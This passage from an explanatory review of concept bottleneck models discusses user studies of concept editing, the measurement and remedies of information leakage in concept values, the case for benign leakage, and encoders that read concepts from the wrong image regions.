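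That comparison is no longer fully random, because people who chose to edit may have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the whole gain, since the same exclusion made no difference on emails, where 31 of 87 participants never edited. Their argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because extra effort may help more in an unfamiliar task.

Participants were also right more often on bird images where they edited a concept (88%) than on images where they didn't (79%). The difference held among people who edited at least once, but they may have edited mainly the images they could judge well.

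### Why editing helped more on birds

Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottlenecks are more likely to help when people find the task difficult, the concepts are easy to recognise, and people use the editing tool. The bird task met the first two conditions better than the email task did. When two of the researchers labelled the concepts independently, they agreed on 90% of the labels for birds but only 74% for emails, whose concepts included "operational tone".

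Another possible explanation is that editing had more room to improve the bird model than the email model. When given the annotated concept values instead of the detected ones, the email label predictor was 93% accurate on test data, compared with 92.3% for the full model, so even perfect editing could have added little accuracy. The bird label predictor classified all 59 test photographs correctly when given the annotated values, while the full model was 81.4% accurate. The two studies differed in all these respects, and their design can't separate the effects.

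Both tasks also had only two possible answers and six concepts. With more classes, people may be less sure of their answers and benefit more from help, but they would usually have more concepts to check. Bogani and colleagues did not systematically vary how accurately the model detected its concepts. In an exploratory analysis of the bird data, people who saw fixed concepts seemed more likely to reject a correct label when more of the concepts were wrong. This effect differed significantly between the fixed and editable groups, but was not clear in either group alone.

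### Supervising a model through its concepts

The cases that matter most to someone supervising a model are those it gets wrong, and the evidence is weakest there. Participants who could edit concepts correctly classified 60% of the bird images that the model got wrong, or 65% after excluding participants who never edited. Unaided participants averaged 73% overall and 74% on images the model got right, which implies roughly 70% on those it got wrong. The differences were not significant, but they give no reason to think that editable concepts help people catch more of a model's errors than they would unaided. Where errors have serious consequences, an organisation could ask its reviewers to record their own judgement before seeing the model's.

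Bogani and colleagues attribute the rise from 83% to 86% mainly to better resistance to the model's errors. But the model was wrong on only a fifth of the images, so the five-point gain on those images adds about 1 point to the overall figure. The gain from 89% to 91% on the other images adds about 1.6 points.

If a log shows no edits, the reviewer may have agreed with the model's concept values or never checked them. Participants edited only 33% of the wrong values for birds and 22% for emails, whereas a simulated expert corrects every value it checks. Participants also edited 5% of the correct values for birds and 9% for emails.

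Developers can test in advance whether supervision through concepts could work by inserting the true concept values and measuring how much accuracy rises. If it barely changes, as with the emails, better editing tools won't help, and the developers need different concepts or a different label predictor. If it rises a lot, the interface could direct reviewers to the one or two concepts most likely to change the answer. Shin and colleagues' rules are an obvious starting point, but the team tested them only with simulated corrections. Bogani and colleagues showed people all six concepts every time. It is still unknown whether such prompts would persuade the third of people who never edit to start doing so.

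## Finding and limiting leakage in concept values

Leakage is another reason a correct edit to a concept can make a model's answer worse. If the concept's value also carries other information that the label predictor relies on, the edit erases that information.

### A hidden feature in a correct value

Suppose every bird in a collection is striped, and the task is to separate two species that differ only in whether the tail is forked. "Forked tail" isn't on the concept list. The concept encoder outputs 0.9 for "striped" when the tail is forked and 0.7 when it isn't. Both values are above 0.5, so the model gets the concept right for every bird. The label predictor computes

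score = 20 × (c − 0.8),

where c is the value for "striped" and a positive score means the fork-tailed species. The score is 2 for a forked tail and −2 otherwise, which the logistic function turns into probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The model identifies every bird correctly.

A birdwatcher now checks the stripes and sets c to its true value, 1. The score becomes 4 for every bird, so the model assigns them all to the fork-tailed species. If half the birds have forked tails, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

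The usual training objective does not prevent this. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that the concept loss only requires each value to predict its concept well. In the worst case, a single value could encode the whole image and still meet that requirement.

Researchers noticed leakage soon after Koh and colleagues' 2020 paper. In 2021, Mahinpei and colleagues showed that a label predictor can exploit information about other concepts or about the answer when it receives probabilities or raw scores instead of yes-or-no values. Sinha and Zhang report in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) that joint training caused significant leakage even when Mahinpei and colleagues decorrelated the concepts. Also in 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues found that encoders that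 predicted concepts accurately also relied on parts of the image unrelated to the concept. In 2022, Havasi and colleagues connected leakage to incomplete concept lists and proposed passing only yes-or-no values to the label predictor.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, use information theory to quantify leakage. They distinguish *concepts-task* leakage, which is extra information about the answer, from *interconcept* leakage, which is extra information about other concepts. Write Cᵢ for the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ for the encoder's value, Y for the answer and I for mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The two kinds of leakage are present when

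- concepts-task: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)
- interconcept: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ).

In the example, the true value of "striped" is the same for every bird, so it gives no information about the species. The encoder's value identifies the species, which is one bit of information, so there is one bit of concepts-task leakage. If "forked tail" were also on the list, the "striped" value would have one bit of interconcept leakage too. Leakage is measured against the true concept values because concepts are often correlated. If striped birds usually had forked tails, the true "striped" value would also give information about the tail, and that wouldn't count as leakage.

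Researchers can only estimate these quantities for real models, because concept values are usually continuous and may be long vectors. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) uses artificial data in which the researchers control the amount of leakage, so they can check an estimate against a known setting. They compute each label from the true concepts plus a separate leakage term, and vary how much of the remaining input goes into that term.

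Comparing totals can also miss leakage when the encoder is inaccurate. Suppose a true concept provides 0.5 bits of information about the answer. If the encoder recovers only 0.3 bits of this and adds 0.2 bits from an unlisted feature, the totals still match.

Parisini and colleagues report that their scores predict how models behave under intervention. However, no score computed from the concept values alone can fully determine that behavior, because the effect of an edit also depends on how the label predictor uses those values. For example, if the predictor does not use the leaked information, removing it will not change the predictions.

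### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to use *hard concept values*, which are rounded to 0 or 1 before the label predictor receives them. Values of 0.9 and 0.7 both become 1, which removes the information about the tail. Rounding also discards real uncertainty about a concept, since 0.51 and 0.99 both become 1.

Hard values can still leak information through the encoder's mistakes. If the encoder wrongly marks a bird as yellow only when its tail is forked, the label predictor can learn to use that error. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* describes leakage as weaker through hard values than through soft ones. Sinha and Zhang's survey states the opposite, but that can't be right for any given encoder, because rounding a value can only remove information.

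With *independent training*, the label predictor never receives the encoder's values during training, so it can't learn that 0.9 and 0.7 mean different things. The label also doesn't influence the encoder. Accuracy is lower when the concept list is incomplete, because the predictor can't learn to use information beyond the listed concepts.

*Information penalties* add a term to the training loss that discourages the encoder from storing anything except the concept. Almudévar and colleagues call the result a *minimal concept bottleneck model*. They want each value zⱼ to satisfy

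I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ) = 0,

which means that once the true concept is known, the value reveals nothing more about the image X. For yes-or-no concepts, the method gives each value a target of +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The encoder outputs a mean for each value, and random noise with variance 1 is added to it. The penalty for each concept is then

½ × (encoder's output − target)²,

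multiplied by a weight γ that sets how strongly the penalty counts against accuracy.

On this unbounded scale, the example's probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 correspond to scores of about 2.20 and 0.85. Their penalties are 0.32 and 2.32, so training pushes both scores towards 3 and narrows the gap that encodes the tail. Without the noise, a label predictor could use even a tiny gap. With the noise, the original gap of 1.35 limits accuracy to about 75%. If the penalty shrinks the gap to 0.1, the limit falls to about 52%.

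The fixed targets also give interventions a clear meaning. A person marks a concept as present by setting it to 3, without needing Koh and colleagues' percentile rule. Almudévar and colleagues report that their models are easier to interpret and intervene on than existing alternatives. But the penalty suppresses legitimate uncertainty about a blurred photograph as well as leaked information about a forked tail. It pushes the scores of all striped birds towards the same value, including those whose stripes are barely visible.

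*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Benign Leakage in Static Concept Embedding Models* proposes a related remedy for concept embedding models. It replaces their image-dependent vectors with fixed ones, which can't carry details of a particular image. According to the paper, predictions from the concepts alone may then be less accurate.

*A more complete concept list* removes the reason for leakage instead of blocking it. The table applies each remedy to the example, assuming the remedy works perfectly.

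| Design | Accuracy before any edit | Accuracy after setting concepts to their true values |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky value | 100% | 50% |
| Hard values | 50% | 50% |
| Independent training | 50% | 50% |
| Information penalty | 50% | 50% |
| "Forked tail" added to the list | 100% | 100% |

Only the longer list keeps the accuracy, but someone has to know that tails matter and label them. A large drop in accuracy when leakage is blocked is a sign that the list lacks something the task needs.

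### The argument for keeping some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage, as most papers on the subject do, makes concept models impractical. The argument starts from the fact that real concept lists are rarely complete. Lists written by language models haven't solved this, because the resulting models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks.

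A strict bottleneck loses accuracy when its list of concepts is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga cites user studies as evidence that people find such losses highly undesirable, even in exchange for interpretability. Designers can then either give up on concept models for most real tasks or let through some information that the listed concepts don't cover. He prefers to let the information through, provided that it doesn't interfere with interventions.

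He calls leakage of this kind *benign*. Each concept's representation must consist of a concept part C̄ᵢ, which an intervention changes, and a residual part Rᵢ, which it leaves alone. Writing R for all the residual parts together, C for the listed concepts and −i for "all except concept i", he requires two conditions:

- *Sufficiency:* I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residual parts contain everything in the image that helps predict the answer and that the listed concepts miss.
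- *Localization:* I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). Whatever a concept adds to the prediction is in the part that an intervention changes.

In the bird example, a model with benign leakage would store the stripes in one number and the tail in another. Setting "striped" to 1 would leave the second number unchanged, and accuracy would stay at 100%.

Separating the numbers isn't enough, because the label predictor might ignore the named ones. This happens in *hybrid* models, whose side channel is a set of unnamed values, when developers train them in the ordinary way. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore adds a second loss to training. For each example, software replaces all the concept parts with their true values c, and the loss measures the error in the answer that results:

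L_int = average of L_Y(f(g(x | C := c)), y).

For a given encoder, the lowest value this loss can reach is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once C and R are known,

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so the model can lower the loss only by storing more useful information in R. Minimising L_int therefore produces sufficiency. The proof assumes that an intervention changes only the concept part, and that the label predictor is flexible enough to represent the true probabilities.

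Localization has no such proof, but Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that it follows from neural networks' tendency to learn simple solutions. When training supplies the true value of "striped" in a fixed place, using it there is simpler than storing it again somewhere else. Concept embedding models already benefit from a similar effect, because their developers randomly insert true concept values during training.

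### How well leaky models responded to corrections

Espinosa Zarlenga tested the idea on the bird photographs after randomly removing three-quarters of the 28 attribute groups, which left 22 concepts. Several leaky designs then no longer improved when software corrected their concepts, including a joint model with raw scores, a hybrid model with 500 unnamed values, and a concept embedding model trained without random interventions. With all 112 concepts, every leaky design improved under correction, though some improved less than the independent model, so the failure to improve comes from leakage combined with an incomplete concept list.

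Adding L_int made all of these designs respond to corrections on the shortened list. The hybrid model identified 73.3% of birds correctly before any correction, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck. The two models predicted concepts about equally well, with an average AUROC of 0.937 for the hybrid and 0.939 for the independent bottleneck.

To check whether the hybrid and independent models used concepts in a similar way, Espinosa Zarlenga compared which five values had the largest weights for each species in each model's label predictor. On average, the two models had 4.31 of the five in common, even though the hybrid model had 522 values. Two independent models that differed only in their random initialization had 4.45 in common. A hybrid model trained without L_int had only 2.01 in common with the independent model.

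One experiment used an ordinary network trained without a concept loss. During training with L_int, 22 chosen neurons were overwritten with the true concept values, and the network learned to respond to edits of those neurons. Without edits, these neurons predicted the corresponding concepts with an average AUROC of 0.808, which supports the idea that L_int encourages localization.

He found similar patterns on four other datasets, but the loss couldn't fix every design. On animal photographs with only 9 of 85 attributes, a joint model with one probability per concept was initially more accurate than the independent model, but it got worse as software corrected its concepts. As in the bird example, intervening on such a model overwrites the only place where it can store leaked information.

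### What a strict bottleneck still offers

These results refute the claim that leakage always stops interventions from working, but they are a weaker defence of leaky models' explanations. Most of the hybrid model's 26-point advantage presumably comes through its 500 unnamed values, and a person reading the 22 concepts can't see that part of the decision.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete list of concepts can fully explain its predictions, so leaky models are no worse in this respect. That is true of explaining why a bird belongs to its species, but not of explaining why the model gave its answer, which is usually what someone auditing a model for hidden influences needs to know. In a strict bottleneck, the concept values and the label predictor completely determine the answer, even when it is wrong.

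Comparing the five largest weights doesn't settle the matter either. If five concepts have weights of 2 and 500 unnamed values have weights of 0.1, then when every value is 1, the concepts contribute 10 to the score, their maximum, and the unnamed values contribute 50. Unnamed values can also be much larger than 1, because nothing restricts their range. A better test would add up the contributions of the concepts and the unnamed values separately for each prediction.

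Correcting a concept also differs from asking a hypothetical question. The radiologist in Koh and colleagues' example may want to know what the arthritis grade would have been without the bone spur. L_int trains a model only on true concept values, so during training the residual parts always come from an image that matches those values. If the radiologist marks the spur as absent when it is plainly visible in the X-ray, the residual parts may still contain signs of it, and the grade may hardly change. The experiments measured accuracy after correct edits and didn't test hypothetical ones.

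There is a strong case for controlled leakage in a tool meant mainly for accurate prediction with occasional expert corrections. When people need to know everything that influenced a decision, the accuracy lost by using a strict bottleneck may be acceptable, or it may be a reason to add concepts first.

Espinosa Zarlenga compares his approach to work on language models. Researchers in that field assume that activations contain far more than any list of concepts, and they try to locate each concept within them. Steering along one direction also leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. On this view, a leaky concept model is closer to an ordinary network with built-in probes than to Koh and colleagues' original design.

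### Corrections on unfamiliar images

Leakage causes another problem when a model is used on images that differ from its training images. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) found a weakness in existing models when an expert corrects concepts on such images. The 2026 defence cites this work as evidence that leakage may severely reduce the benefit of interventions under distribution shift, and doesn't try to refute it.

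An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model gives a species the score

4 × stripe − 2 + r,

where r is an unnamed residual value that stays between −1 and 1 on the training photographs. In thick fog, the encoder outputs 0.2 for "stripe" and −5 for r, a value it never produced in training. The score is −6.2. A birdwatcher who can make out the stripes sets "stripe" to 1, but the score rises only to −3, and the model still rejects the right species. In a strict bottleneck without r, the same correction would raise the score from −1.2 to 2.

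Benign leakage doesn't protect against this, because it requires the residual part to remain after an intervention. The information this preserves is useful on familiar images but harmful on unfamiliar ones. In a strict bottleneck, the image has no further influence on the answer once a person has corrected every concept, so the fog makes no difference as long as the relation between concepts and species hasn't changed.

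Developers can limit the damage by making the model less dependent on the residual part. MixCEM, a design from the 2025 work, keeps the leaked information separate from the concept part and randomly switches it off during training. Espinosa Zarlenga used the same technique in 2026 on a dataset of scenes with only about 20 images per class, switching off 75% of the unnamed values at a time so that the model couldn't memorise the training images. Another design, GlanceNets, is meant to detect and reject inputs unlike the training data. The 2026 experiments varied the completeness and quality of the concept labels but not the kind of image, so they don't show whether L_int alone is enough under distribution shift.

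### Concepts read from the wrong part of an image

A concept value can be free of leakage and still come from the wrong evidence. Suppose grey crowns and black wings always occur together in a dataset of birds. An encoder could then predict "grey crown" by looking only at the wings. Its values would match the true labels, so they would contain no extra information about the answer or any other concept, and both leakage measures would be zero. The error would appear only when a bird had one feature without the other.

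Margeloiu and colleagues found evidence of this problem using saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output. The maps for individual concepts highlighted the relevant body part but also irrelevant areas such as the background. Raman and colleagues later tested for the problem more directly by masking the part of the image that contained a concept. According to Sinha and Zhang, the models still output values for concepts that the mask completely hid.

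Koh and colleagues' bird dataset gives all birds of a species the same attribute labels, so an encoder can do well by recognising the species and inferring attributes the image doesn't show. A confident value for a hidden crown may be correct, but it will mislead a user who takes it as a report of what is visible, and it will probably be wrong for a bird that is unusual for its species.

None of the remedies for leakage addresses this failure. Rounding a value or training the label predictor separately doesn't change which parts of the image the encoder uses, and an information penalty removes nothing if the value already matches the concept. Sinha and Zhang describe methods that tie concepts to image regions through learned prototypes, which are typical examples the model compares with parts of the image.

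Developers can check an existing encoder for leakage by masking parts of images. Covering the crown should make the value for "grey crown" uncertain, while covering everything else should leave it about the same. Masked images are unlike the training data, so a strange output could be caused by the mask. Photographs of birds with unusual combinations of attributes avoid this problem, though they may be hard to find.
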